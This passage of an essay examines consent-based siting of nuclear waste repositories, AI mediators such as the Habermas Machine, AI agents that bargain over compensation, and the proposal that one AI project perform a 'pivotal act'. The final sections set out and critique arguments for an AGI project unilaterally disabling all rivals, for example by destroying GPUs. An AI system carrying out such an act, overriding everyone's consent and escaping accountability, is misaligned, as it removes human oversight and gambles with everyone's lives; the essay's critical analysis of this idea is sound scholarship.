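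| Years spent choosing the site | 5 (1982–1987) | 18 (1983–2001) | 17 (1992–2009) | 14 (2010–2024) |
| State in October 2026 | Licensing suspended | Licensed, not yet operating | Under construction | Under assessment |

Four countries are a small sample, and Nevada differed from the other sites in ways unrelated to the procedure. It had no nuclear power stations and had been used for atomic bomb tests for years. Even so, only the consent procedures led to construction that has continued, though naming a site took about three times as long under them.

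### When an offer of payment backfires

When a community can refuse a nuclear waste site, offering money is an obvious way to win its consent. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Frey and Oberholzer-Gee tested this approach in Switzerland. They started from Richard Titmuss's 1970 claim that paying blood donors weakens their sense of civic duty. Economists had generally assumed that payment adds to the motivation people already get from duty.

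The pair surveyed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a village that the authorities were considering as a site for low- and medium-level waste. Interviewers first asked whether people would accept the repository, and 50.8 per cent said they would. They then asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament compensated every resident with $2,175, $4,350 or $6,525 a year, depending on the group. Acceptance fell to 24.6 per cent. Interviewers raised the offer for those who refused, up to $8,700, and only one person changed their mind. A second survey of 206 people in other places under consideration found a smaller fall, from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the research.

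Frey and Oberholzer-Gee favoured Titmuss's explanation that offering money turned accepting the site from a citizen's duty to the country into a sale, at a price most people thought too low or improper. A generous offer might instead have suggested that the site was more dangerous than people had thought, but few respondents saw such a connection when the interviewers asked. People might also have been holding out for more money, although that fits poorly with how little the higher offers achieved.

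The answers were hypothetical, and asking the same people twice may have led some of them to show that they could not be bought. The village's later vote also complicates the result, because in 1994 Wolfenschiessen accepted the repository as part of a deal that included compensation for the community. People may resent a payment to each household but still welcome money for the village as a whole.

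American surveys differ on whether payments increase local support for a waste site. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, questioned 1,001 Nevadans and found that annual payments did not significantly reduce opposition. Willingness to accept Yucca Mountain depended more on the perceived risk to future generations and on trust in the Department of Energy. *Incentives and the Siting of Radioactive Waste Facilities*, which draws on a 1980 survey of rural Wisconsin, suggests that incentives may raise local support, but notes that the evidence is limited. Both findings could hold if payments increase support among people who already think the site is safe and have little effect on those who don't. If so, benefits should be offered after the studies and the independent advice. In 1987 Congress made its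 offer to Nevada in the same law that eliminated the alternative sites.

### The formal limit on unanimous consent

Consent in Eurajoki meant a majority on the council. A stricter idea of consent would give every affected person a veto, and in a large group that almost guarantees failure. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved a theorem to this effect. Its main conditions are these:

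- The group faces a yes-or-no decision, and everyone must agree.
- Only the person concerned knows how much they would gain or lose.
- These gains and losses are statistically independent, so that one person's tells you nothing about another's.
- Any compensation has to come out of the gains from the project, with no outside subsidy.

Under these conditions, and some mild technical ones, the probability that the group agrees to a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows the project is worthwhile overall. The problem would disappear if the project yielded enough to pay every member for the worst loss anyone might suffer. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) therefore describes the result as depending on the cost per head and on how people's valuations are distributed.

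Suppose, for example, that a project brings in 6 for each member of a group, which they can share out as they like. Nine people in ten would lose 2 from the project and one in ten would lose 10, but nobody else can tell who is who. The average loss is 2.8, so the project is almost certainly worth doing. If the organisers offer everyone 6, any heavy loser will refuse and block the project. If they offer 10 to anyone who claims a heavy loss, the light losers will claim one too, and the organisers will have to pay 10 per person with only 6 available.

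Organisers can do better with a scheme that pays more to people who report heavy losses but drops the project if too many people report them. People then have some reason to be honest, because exaggerating their losses might cause a project they want to be dropped. The last column below gives the highest probability of agreement that any such scheme could reach in this example.

| Size of group | Everyone accepts a flat offer of 6 | Best possible scheme |
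|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 70% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 9% |
| 1,000 | Practically nil | Less than one in a million |

One exaggerated claim can easily tip the decision in a group of ten but hardly ever does in a group of a thousand, so people in large groups risk little by exaggerating. Lehrer and Neeman (2000) give this explanation in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* and extend the result to groups in which people know a good deal about their neighbours, provided that the procedure treats everyone alike regardless of identity. Earlier theorists had shown that even slight correlations between people's information could, in principle, be used to give them a reason to be honest. Lehrer and Neeman reply that this requires the organisers to know what each person believes about particular other people, which is unrealistic in a large group. Their best practical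 example is oil fields, where landowners do better if they run a shared field as one unit and generally agree on this. Yet as late as 1975, more than a century after the first American discovery, as many as 60 per cent of fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent in Texas were still not fully unified.

Faster bargaining, for instance by AI agents that negotiate compensation, would not by itself remove the obstacle, which arises because people have reason to conceal information.

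A small host community escapes this problem because several of the conditions do not hold. It decides by majority, so one resident who exaggerates cannot block the project. The developer can also go to another community, which limits what any one of them can demand. Most importantly, the money comes from outside. In the example, raising the sum from 6 to 10 a head would let the organisers pay everybody as if they were heavy losers, so nobody would need to be honest. This is affordable when the group is small. Ignace's C$170 million is roughly C$140,000 per resident but less than 1 per cent of the project's C$26 billion cost.

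The electricity customers who pay cannot veto the charge on their bills. These procedures therefore require consent from the few people who may lose a lot, but not from the many who lose a little. They also do not protect every individual, since the 23 per cent who voted no in Ignace may lose more than they receive.

### Which communities say yes, and who else should have a say

Critics of consent-based siting object that it selects the communities least able to refuse. The record partly supports them. Finland and Sweden both chose sites next to existing nuclear power stations, and Ignace is a small town that lost its mines. A poor town may accept a sum that a rich one would reject, even if both face the same risk.

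But people who live beside a reactor also know more about the industry than most, and that familiarity may give them good reason to trust it, though it may also be a sign of dependence. It would be odd to protect a poor town by forbidding it to accept an offer. A better safeguard is to make refusal easy, by paying for independent advice whatever the town decides and by leaving promptly if it says no, as SKB did in Malå. A town's consent is also no evidence of whether a design is safe. Some corrosion experts fear that the copper canisters in Sweden could leak after only 100 years, taz reports.

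Neighbouring communities' objections are harder to answer. The Canadian site lies 43 kilometres from Ignace but only 21 from Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Public Notice* (2026). In October 2024 the chiefs of Grand Council Treaty #3, which represents First Nations across the surrounding territory, unanimously passed a resolution against the project. Communities along the transport routes had no vote either. The result can depend entirely on where the boundary is drawn. Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, has long supported finishing the licence review, while the state of Nevada has fought it. Wolfenschiessen supported the project proposed there, but the voters of its canton then rejected it in 1995 and again in 2002. Switzerland responded by abolishing the cantonal veto.

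West Virginia made the opposite mistake this year when it volunteered a quarry near Harpers Ferry before telling the people who lived there. The governor withdrew the offer after they protested. Wherever the line is drawn around the people to be included, someone outside it will bear some risk, so a rule is needed for how large a loss entitles a person to be included. Giving every neighbour a veto would bring back the problem Mailath and Postlewaite described, but giving them a hearing, a share of the benefits or a seat on the monitoring body would not.

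Consent is also slow, but it accounts for only part of the time these projects take. Finland took 43 years to go from its first plans to an operating licence, but Eurajoki and Parliament had both agreed by 2001. Engineering and safety review took up most of the remaining 25 years. STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* explains that the regulator's deadline for its opinion on the operating licence slipped three times, partly because Posiva had changed its design, including the type of clay meant to keep radioactive material from spreading.

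Canada is now trying to speed up this later stage. In September 2026 the government gave notice that it might designate the repository a project of national interest, which could streamline federal approvals (Law, 2026, *Canada issues notice about nuclear waste repository as possible national interest*). We the Nuclear Free North, a group that campaigns against the project, argues in *Federal Initiative to Fast-Track Approvals for Deep Geological Repository* (2026) that designation would guarantee approval and probably end the full impact assessment. If the group is right, the government would be weakening a safeguard after the host communities had voted.

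The US Department of Energy considers spent fuel safe at reactor sites for the foreseeable future, so a country can spend 14 to 18 years finding a willing host. A danger expected within five years would not leave time for that. Governments could still use parts of the procedure, such as outside money and independent advice, but they would have to decide before the emergency began who may refuse.

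## AI as mediator in public deliberation and bargaining

Governments that seek agreement spend a lot of time hearing people's views and looking for terms those people can accept. Some researchers believe AI can do this work quickly enough to fix slow democratic procedures, so that a small group would not need to replace them. An AI system could mediate by collecting people's views and drafting a common position. It could also act as one person's bargaining agent, stating that person's losses and negotiating compensation.

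### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine. Its makers, most of them at Google DeepMind, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how a group of about five people uses it:

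1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, judging from what that member wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting the votes in an election, and shows the group the drafts that do best.
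5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine drafts and selects revised statements, which the members rank again.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The members never talk to each other, so they don't face the pressure of an audience, but they also have no chance to build trust.

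The counting rule in step 4 prevents similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three of five members favour one compromise and two favour another. If the machine words the first compromise in three slightly different ways, each version may get one first-choice vote, and the rival would win with two if only first choices counted. The Schulze method, for example, avoids this by comparing drafts in pairs, so each version of the first compromise beats the rival by three to two.

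*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a follow-up essay by Tessler and others, explains why the machine counts rankings instead of adding up how strongly people like or dislike each statement. Adding up strength of feeling would assume that one person's can be weighed against another's, and it would reward people who overstate theirs. Rankings reduce this problem, but when losses fall mainly on a few people, the most important fact is how much each person would lose, and rankings leave that out. Someone who would lose 5 and someone who would lose 500 may both put the same statement last, and their rankings would count the same. The machine can get this information only from what they write.

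### What the first experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited online. To compare the machine with human mediators, the team formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were amateurs, though they had some training and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members chose the machine's statement over the human's 56 per cent of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the group's opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

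This is a modest advantage, and the human mediators had no critique round that might have improved their work. The machine's speed was more impressive, as it produced statements in seconds while people took several minutes.

Participants' critiques improved the machine's statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the first in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. People might simply favour a text they have worked on, so the team also tested a version of the machine that did not use the critiques, and the groups ranked its statements lower.

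Participants' own positions also moved closer together after deliberation. The team measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a three-to-two group adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such change in every five groups. In the first of three sets of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. But it seemed to rise in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement, so private mediation may produce the effect whether the mediator is a human or an AI.

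The machine's statements reflected minority opinions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and by the team's measure their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques. Opinion still moved towards the majority more often (29 to 32 per cent of rounds) than towards the minority (20 to 26 per cent).

The team also tested the machine on a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to discuss public questions. The team recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. They discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions in April and May 2023, and agreement rose about as much as in the earlier tests. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views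 on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert witnesses, and its statements were not binding.

These early results come from a machine that ran on Chinchilla, a language model that the follow-up essay already calls dated. Newer models will not necessarily mediate better. Chinchilla predicted people's rankings better than a larger, more modern general-purpose model because the team had trained it on participants' actual preferences.

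### Later tests with live discussion

Experiments published in 2026 put AI systems into live group chats, which tests the wider idea but does not replicate the original procedure. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide a real donation budget among charities. In each round, members proposed their own splits, talked for five minutes and then proposed again. In the larger of two studies (675 participants), groups with an AI facilitator did not come significantly closer to agreement than groups without one.

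Participants still preferred having the facilitator, mainly because the discussion felt more inclusive, although neither the transcripts nor the surveys showed more equal participation. The facilitators also shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions. A government should therefore not take participants' satisfaction as evidence that a mediator was neutral. Tessler and colleagues had found no sign that bias in the machine's statements caused people to change their opinions, so the risk may depend on the design.

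Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a better result on a different kind of problem. They asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates. Together, the members of each group had enough information to find the right answer, but each member's own information pointed to a wrong one. The AI facilitator, which did not have the answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too early. Groups with a facilitator chose correctly 56.5 per cent of the time, against 32.6 per cent for groups without one. Even so, groups with a shared facilitator disclosed on average only 2.3 of the six facts about the best candidate known to only one member, compared with 1.7 in unaided groups.

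One explanation for the difference is that AI helps more when people have different information than when they have conflicting goals. Disputes over waste sites involve both. An AI facilitator might help a town and a developer share what they know about the site's geology and the jobs the project would create, but they might still disagree just as much about whether to build.

People must also be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would facilitate, especially if they were sceptical about AI. Many sceptics could therefore decline to join an assembly run this way.

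### What the participants stood to lose

None of these experiments asked anyone to accept a binding, concentrated loss.

| Experiment | What the group decided | What a participant could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | The wording of a shared statement on public policy | Nothing |
| Parisi and colleagues | How to divide donations | Nothing, since the money went to charities |
| Córdova and colleagues | Which candidate was best | A bonus that all three members won or lost together |

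The experiment in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) comes closer, because its participants had opposing interests. They divided 100 points among the issues in a dispute by how much each mattered to them, and earned a bonus for achieving their highest-ranked goals. But missing a bonus is much less serious than losing a job at a military base.

A better test would give every member of a group real money, put most of one member's share at risk, and let the group take a binding vote with or without an AI mediator. Existing experiments show that AI can help people agree on a text or find a correct answer, but they provide little evidence on whether AI mediation would make the ten losers in the earlier example more willing to accept a loss of 500.

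### What governments do with the results

Public authorities have begun using AI to read what residents write to them. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) gives two American examples. The Engaged California programme first addressed rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires of 2025. In Colorado, the city of Fort Collins used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a highly contested land-use issue, which Weinberg thinks a city government could not have done before. The number of responses analysed does not show whether they changed the city's decision.

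In Taiwan, the vTaiwan initiative informs government policy using Polis, a platform on which people post short statements and vote on each other's. A later project, Recursive Public, added AI summaries of the arguments. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reports that the project ended with a list of priorities for AI and a set of policy guidelines. Someone else would still have to turn these into law.

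According to Peixoto's *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025), the main weakness of public deliberation is that governments seldom act differently afterwards, even when participants agree. The Irish Citizens' Assembly, one of the clearest exceptions Peixoto discusses, did not depend on AI. Its 99 members, chosen by lot, made proposals on abortion that shaped a referendum in which voters changed the constitution.

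The base-closure laws connected advice with action in another way, by putting a commission's list into effect unless Congress rejected it. A legislature could give the result of a public deliberation similar force, or at least promise to vote on it by a fixed date. Only the legislature can make that promise, although AI can make the deliberation cheaper. Faster deliberation would also help little where the delay has another cause, such as the engineering and safety review of Finland's repository.

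### AI agents that negotiate compensation

Bargaining can improve on the terms a mediator finds by paying the people who would lose from them. The AI policy writer Séb Krier and others have proposed that AI agents bargain this way. Each person's agent would work out and state how much its owner would lose from a measure, then negotiate payment with the agents of those who would gain. The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining costs nothing and everyone's rights are clear, people can agree on any measure whose gains exceed its losses.

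In the community of 1,000, the measure that costs ten people 500 each yields a net gain of 4,900, or 4.90 per person. If each person spends time worth more than that studying and negotiating the proposal, the negotiation uses up the entire gain. If agents do the same work for 0.10 per person, the total cost is 100 and 4,800 of the gain remains. Cheaper bargaining could therefore allow some measures to pass that fail today because arranging the payments is too much trouble.

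Bargaining through AI agents would not stop people from exaggerating, which is the problem behind Mailath and Postlewaite's result. An agent acting in its owner's interest has the same reason as the owner to claim 1,500 for a loss of 500, and may do so more convincingly. The winners' agents have a reason to report almost no gain, so that others pay. Agents could reduce the problem by backing their claims with wage records or property prices that the other side's agents could check. But people would lose some privacy, and no record shows how much someone minds leaving a place.

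Hold-outs would remain as well, because the last loser to settle could still ask for nearly the whole gain.

Before the agents could bargain, a legislature or a court would also have to decide who starts with which rights. If the ten may refuse the measure, the winners have to pay them at least 5,000. If the majority may go ahead regardless, the ten would have to pay the winners at least 9,900 to stop, which is more than the 5,000 that stopping is worth to them. The measure passes in both cases, but in the second the ten bear the whole loss.

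An agent that turned every objection into a price might also put people off, as the offer of money did in Wolfenschiessen.

The agents might also fail to represent people accurately. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for absent users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of the answers, and later writes opinions and ranks statements on the user's behalf. Opinions within a deliberation were more alike when agents wrote them from memory (an average similarity of 0.745, where identical texts score 1) than when they followed an interview on the specific topic (0.649), though there were only 33 of the latter. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Agents with longer profiles of their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

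This is a bad sign for bargaining over measures that mainly burden a few people, where the agents' main job is to identify those whose situation is unusual. A separate interview about each measure would help, but it would use some of the time that agents are supposed to save. People's priorities also change during a negotiation. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, the correlation between the priorities that participants gave before and after the dispute was only 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. An agent that kept to its first instructions would have bargained partly for priorities that people no longer held.

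*Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay in favour of AI delegates, reports other failures. Small changes in the wording of a shareholder proposal could reverse an AI system's advice on how to vote. In another test, agents with different goals had to govern themselves, and their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they achieved almost nothing. Agents may therefore bring back some of the time and effort of bargaining that they were meant to remove. The essay treats these as design problems and recommends working on them where mistakes do little harm, such as in school board meetings.

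Better AI agents would presumably win better terms, which would hurt a small town negotiating with a large developer that has a better agent. A public authority could give everybody the same agent, but then one supplier would represent every side.

### What a summary leaves out

Lazar and Manuali accept that language models generally summarise well, but they consider the record of AI in democratic decisions mixed. One of their concerns is lost information, as in a project they describe where a chatbot reduced its whole conversation with each participant to a few key values. They also argue that people who disagree deeply and hold unequal power need fair and transparent procedures to reconcile their interests, and that AI should not replace these procedures. They would keep language models well away from formal decisions and use them to help citizens find information, organise and hold leaders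 to account.

Weinberg illustrates the loss with an imaginary transit plan that attracts 10,000 comments, 200 of them about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold these into a general category or drop them. The Habermas Machine gave minorities more than their proportional weight, as defenders of AI mediation can point out, but it did so in groups of about five. In a group that small, a single dissenter writes a critique that the machine uses and makes up a fifth of the group, whereas the 200 comments are only 2 per cent of the total.

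For larger groups, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the AI would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. If the ten losers were seated at random, about 90 of the tables would have none of them, so their objection could easily disappear as the tables' views were merged. Seating them together would give them a statement of their own, but the organisers would first have to know who they were.

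Another remedy is to publish several statements instead of one. Lazar and Manuali describe a project called Generative Social Choice, which aims to give a statement to every like-minded group large enough to deserve one. If the list has ten statements, a group needs a tenth of the participants to qualify. Ten people in 1,000 would qualify only if the list had 100 statements. Proportional rules protect sizeable minorities, but when harm falls on a few people, their protection needs to depend on how much they stand to lose.

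Agreement may also be the wrong aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the critic Volpe, who points out that Habermas did not want deliberation steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can record a range of views, and that people may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process without agreeing with all of it. This is a good answer if the statement names the disagreement. A statement that records their objection serves someone about to lose 500 better than one so general that everybody can sign it.

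### Temporary assemblies and lasting groups

The follow-up essay on the Habermas Machine opens with the American rules for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors, patients and others argued over a new formula for 20 years, and both medical practitioners and patient groups praised the result. The essay presents how long the process took as its only serious limitation.

Some political scientists draw the opposite lesson from the same case. The participants had conflicting interests but had to keep dealing with each other, and over the years they became a community that could accept a compromise. On this view, people take part in politics mainly as members of lasting groups such as parties, unions and churches. They accept a defeat because their group will still exist at the next contest and may win it. An assembly of strangers disperses after its last session, so the losers have no later chance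 to win.

The argument explains something that the experiments with AI mediators leave out, but it applies to stalled measures as well as successful ones. Lasting relationships within a group make losses easier to bear, but also make it easier for members to block measures that would impose losses. Members of Congress, for example, could trade favours over surplus bases because they had a lasting relationship.

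Peixoto accepts much of the criticism and concludes that AI should help people organise. If it made collective action easier, citizens could put pressure on authorities that ignored them. In Olson's terms, this could matter more to the many than to the few, because far more of the 990 winners might join a campaign if taking part through an agent cost 0.10, whereas the ten losers already had a strong reason to organise. Peixoto admits that his proposal may repeat an old mistake, since earlier reformers had similar hopes for the telegraph, the telephone and cable television.

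### Who owns the mediator

Private companies control most of the tools on which AI-assisted deliberation depends. Weinberg objects that this means they decide which voices to bring forward and how to frame the trade-offs, without any democratic mandate. The problem is sharper when the AI acts as a citizen's agent. *Building Political Superintelligence* describes a citizen who tells an agent to file a complaint against the company whose model it runs on, and asks whether the agent would follow the citizen's wishes or the company's.

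Much of the evidence comes from Google DeepMind, whose employees wrote most of the original study of the Habermas Machine and all of the charity study. However, the charity study's unflattering results suggest that company researchers do not always favour the product.

Weinberg's remedies include open-source platforms under public control and independent tests that would disqualify a tool if it lost more minority views than human summarisers do. Participants should also see how the system has classified their contributions, so that they can object. This kind of check is easier with the Habermas Machine than with an ordinary chatbot, because the machine predicts rankings in a separate step. The follow-up essay suggests showing each member their predicted ranking and letting them correct it.

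*Building Political Superintelligence* proposes a duty of loyalty for personal agents, similar to a trustee's, with technical means of detecting a breach. According to Weinberg, no established international standard yet covers AI tools for public deliberation. A city that buys one must therefore write its own safeguards into the contract, and Weinberg finds that public bodies often waive their right to audit the system or use that right poorly.

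## The proposal that one AI project should act for everyone

The case for empowering a small group is strongest for a danger that might not leave time for deliberation and bargaining, even with AI to speed them up. If several projects are racing to build AI far more capable than people, a mistake by any one of them might kill everyone. Some people have concluded that the first project to succeed should use its AI to stop the others, without waiting for anyone's agreement.

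The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI (2025), the non-profit worked mainly on technical research into safe AI from 2000 to about 2022. It now campaigns for a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, but Yudkowsky's earlier argument is still the clearest account of why one project might act for everyone.

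### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

Yudkowsky set out the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and the problem of aligning it, or making it reliably do what its makers intend. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. AI may improve too fast for people to react. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the game in about a day.
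2. The harm is irreversible. Engineers normally learn from failures, but a misaligned system above a certain level of ability would kill everyone, so its makers must succeed on the "first critical try".
3. Rivals catch up. Two years after the leading project can destroy the world, Yudkowsky expects five others to be able to do so.
4. Restraint by the leader therefore achieves little. If it builds only weak, safe systems, someone else builds a dangerous one a few months later.
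5. So while few projects have AGI, one of them must carry out a pivotal act, a single action meant to end the danger from all later AI projects.

His usual example is using microscopic machines designed by the AGI to "burn all GPUs", the chips that run most AI. He says he does not advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. He also argues that a weak, harmless AI could not stop every rival, because if there were an easy way to do that, people could already use it without AGI.

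The first premise is the easiest to question. Go has fixed rules, so a program can practice by playing millions of games against itself, but there is no comparable way to practice disarming the world's AI projects. Yudkowsky expects a much smarter system to need far less evidence than people do, which would make practice less important. If he is wrong, governments might have years to respond.

Even if he is right, the act itself could go badly. Yudkowsky would accept an AGI with just under a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, because he considers the present course almost certain to kill everyone. Others put the danger much lower. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that Soares, MIRI's president, thinks the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years is above 50 per cent, while the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts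 it at around 10 per cent. Suppose a pivotal act would end the danger if it worked but had a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone. Someone who puts the present risk at 50 per cent would conclude that the act reduces it, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent would conclude that the act triples it. The project would decide using its own estimate, although everyone would bear the risk.

A project that stopped its rivals would also have to decide how to use the delay. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *pivotal acts means something specific* points out that a six-year delay is enough only if somebody has a plan that makes the world safe within that time. Until then the project would have the only powerful AI and could choose the plan. It might hand power back to others, but that would be its own choice, as Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) says of any project with so large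 a lead.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would use a destructive technology.

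One of Bostrom's examples is a world in which anyone can easily make a nuclear weapon at home. If one person in a million wanted to use one, a population of 8 billion would include 8,000 such people. Punishment would come too late, so the authorities would have to watch everyone all the time. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, and he acknowledges that the powers needed for prevention could support a tyranny.

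The same reasoning favours having fewer AI projects. If five projects each have an independent 20 per cent chance of destroying the world by accident, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one does, compared with 20 per cent for a single project. This is a reason to limit the number of projects, but it does not settle who should impose the limit. Bostrom proposes better policing by states and stronger global governance, neither of which requires a private project to appoint itself to act for everyone.

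### Would a single developer be more careful?

The 67 per cent figure is based on the assumption that each project is equally careful however many rivals it has. Competition could make matters worse by tempting projects to skimp on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), where each team can work faster by giving up some safety. The danger generally grew with the number of teams, and also when teams knew more about each other's progress or were more hostile.

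A simpler example shows why. Two equally skilled developers are racing to build an AI, and each can work carefully or hurry. The winner's AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if the winner worked carefully and a 30 per cent chance if it hurried. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one hurries, it always wins. Each developer values its own safe success at 1, its rival's safe success at 0.2 and a disaster at 0. The table gives the average value of each choice to one developer.

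| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Work carefully | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Work hastily | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Each developer does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both therefore hurry and get 0.42 each, although each would get 0.54 if both were careful. A single developer with the same values would get 0.9 by being careful and 0.7 by hurrying, so it would be careful.

The two developers could also solve this problem without merging. If each valued the other's safe success at 0.6, perhaps because they had agreed to share the profits, each would get 0.72 if both were careful and only 0.70 if it alone hurried. They would still have to trust each other, because if one hurries, the other does better by hurrying too.

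A single developer may also hurry because its leaders want to see the benefits in their lifetimes or its funders want their money back. The index page *pivotal acts* lists a 2024 essay by Thomas Cederborg; according to its title, shutting down competitors might not gain much time "due to Internal Time Pressure". Outsiders would also be unable to compare a sole developer's safety record with a rival's.

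Its own staff would be a weaker check as well. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. A project of that size has to convince its workers that what it is doing is at least acceptable, while a project with an AI workforce does not. (80,000 Hours also worries that such a group could seize a state.)

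Forethought, a research organisation, takes seriously the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a de facto world government, and concludes that a private company would be poorly suited to that role. An AGI that obeyed the chief executive would probably make that person an autocrat. Even if the company's normal governance survived, its largest shareholders would hold power. For this scenario Forethought prefers a project led by a coalition of democratic governments, with fixed, weighted votes and an interim agreement that they must renegotiate after some years. It holds these views weakly and does not claim that they settle what would be best overall. The proposal could provide the safety benefits of a single developer without leaving one company in charge, but it would require the negotiations that a pivotal act would avoid.

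### Whether knowledge gives a right to rule

A project might answer that it should decide because it understands AI better than voters or governments do. In the *Republic*, Plato makes the classic case for rule by the knowledgeable. He compares the city to a ship whose sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none has studied navigation, and concludes that philosophers should rule.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, a system that distributes political power according to knowledge or competence. A single vote almost never changes an election, so most voters have little reason to learn about politics, yet their choices bind everyone. Brennan argues that people have a right not to have incompetent decision-makers force important decisions on them. His possible remedies include an exam for voters, extra votes for the well informed, and a council of competent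 citizens that could veto laws but not make them.

Brennan's argument supports a pivotal act less than it may appear to. His schemes involve a public test of competence, and most of them leave the decision with a large number of voters. When a project decides to stop its rivals, only the project itself has judged its competence. On Yudkowsky's account, the first critical try has to succeed, so nobody could have a record of success at the task. People who want competent government would therefore have grounds to object to the project too.

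Even if the project does know best, it doesn't follow that it may decide for everyone. Estlund calls this inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know what a patient should eat, for example, but cannot order the patient to eat it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund argues that political power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. An exam used to choose the experts could also select people whose shared biases do more harm than their knowledge does good.

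Estlund allows for authority without actual consent in some emergencies. He imagines a flight attendant who, after a crash, orders a passenger to help the injured. The passenger would be wrong to refuse and so has a duty to obey. A defender of the pivotal act could say that the arrival of AGI is a similar emergency. But everyone on the plane can see that it has crashed, whereas people disagree about how dangerous AI is. A pivotal act could also kill the people it is meant to protect, which the flight attendant's order is unlikely to do.

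The defender could instead give up any claim to authority and plead necessity, like someone who breaks down a neighbour's door to put out a fire. A court can still make that person justify the damage. A project that could disarm all its rivals might be able to ignore any court, so it would not meet the last condition in Bovens's definition of accountability, that the actor may face consequences.

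### Critch's objections and the replies

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably cause it. But he denies that the first project with a safe AGI should therefore attack the others. He wrote that the leading AI companies did not seem to hold this view, but that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously did.

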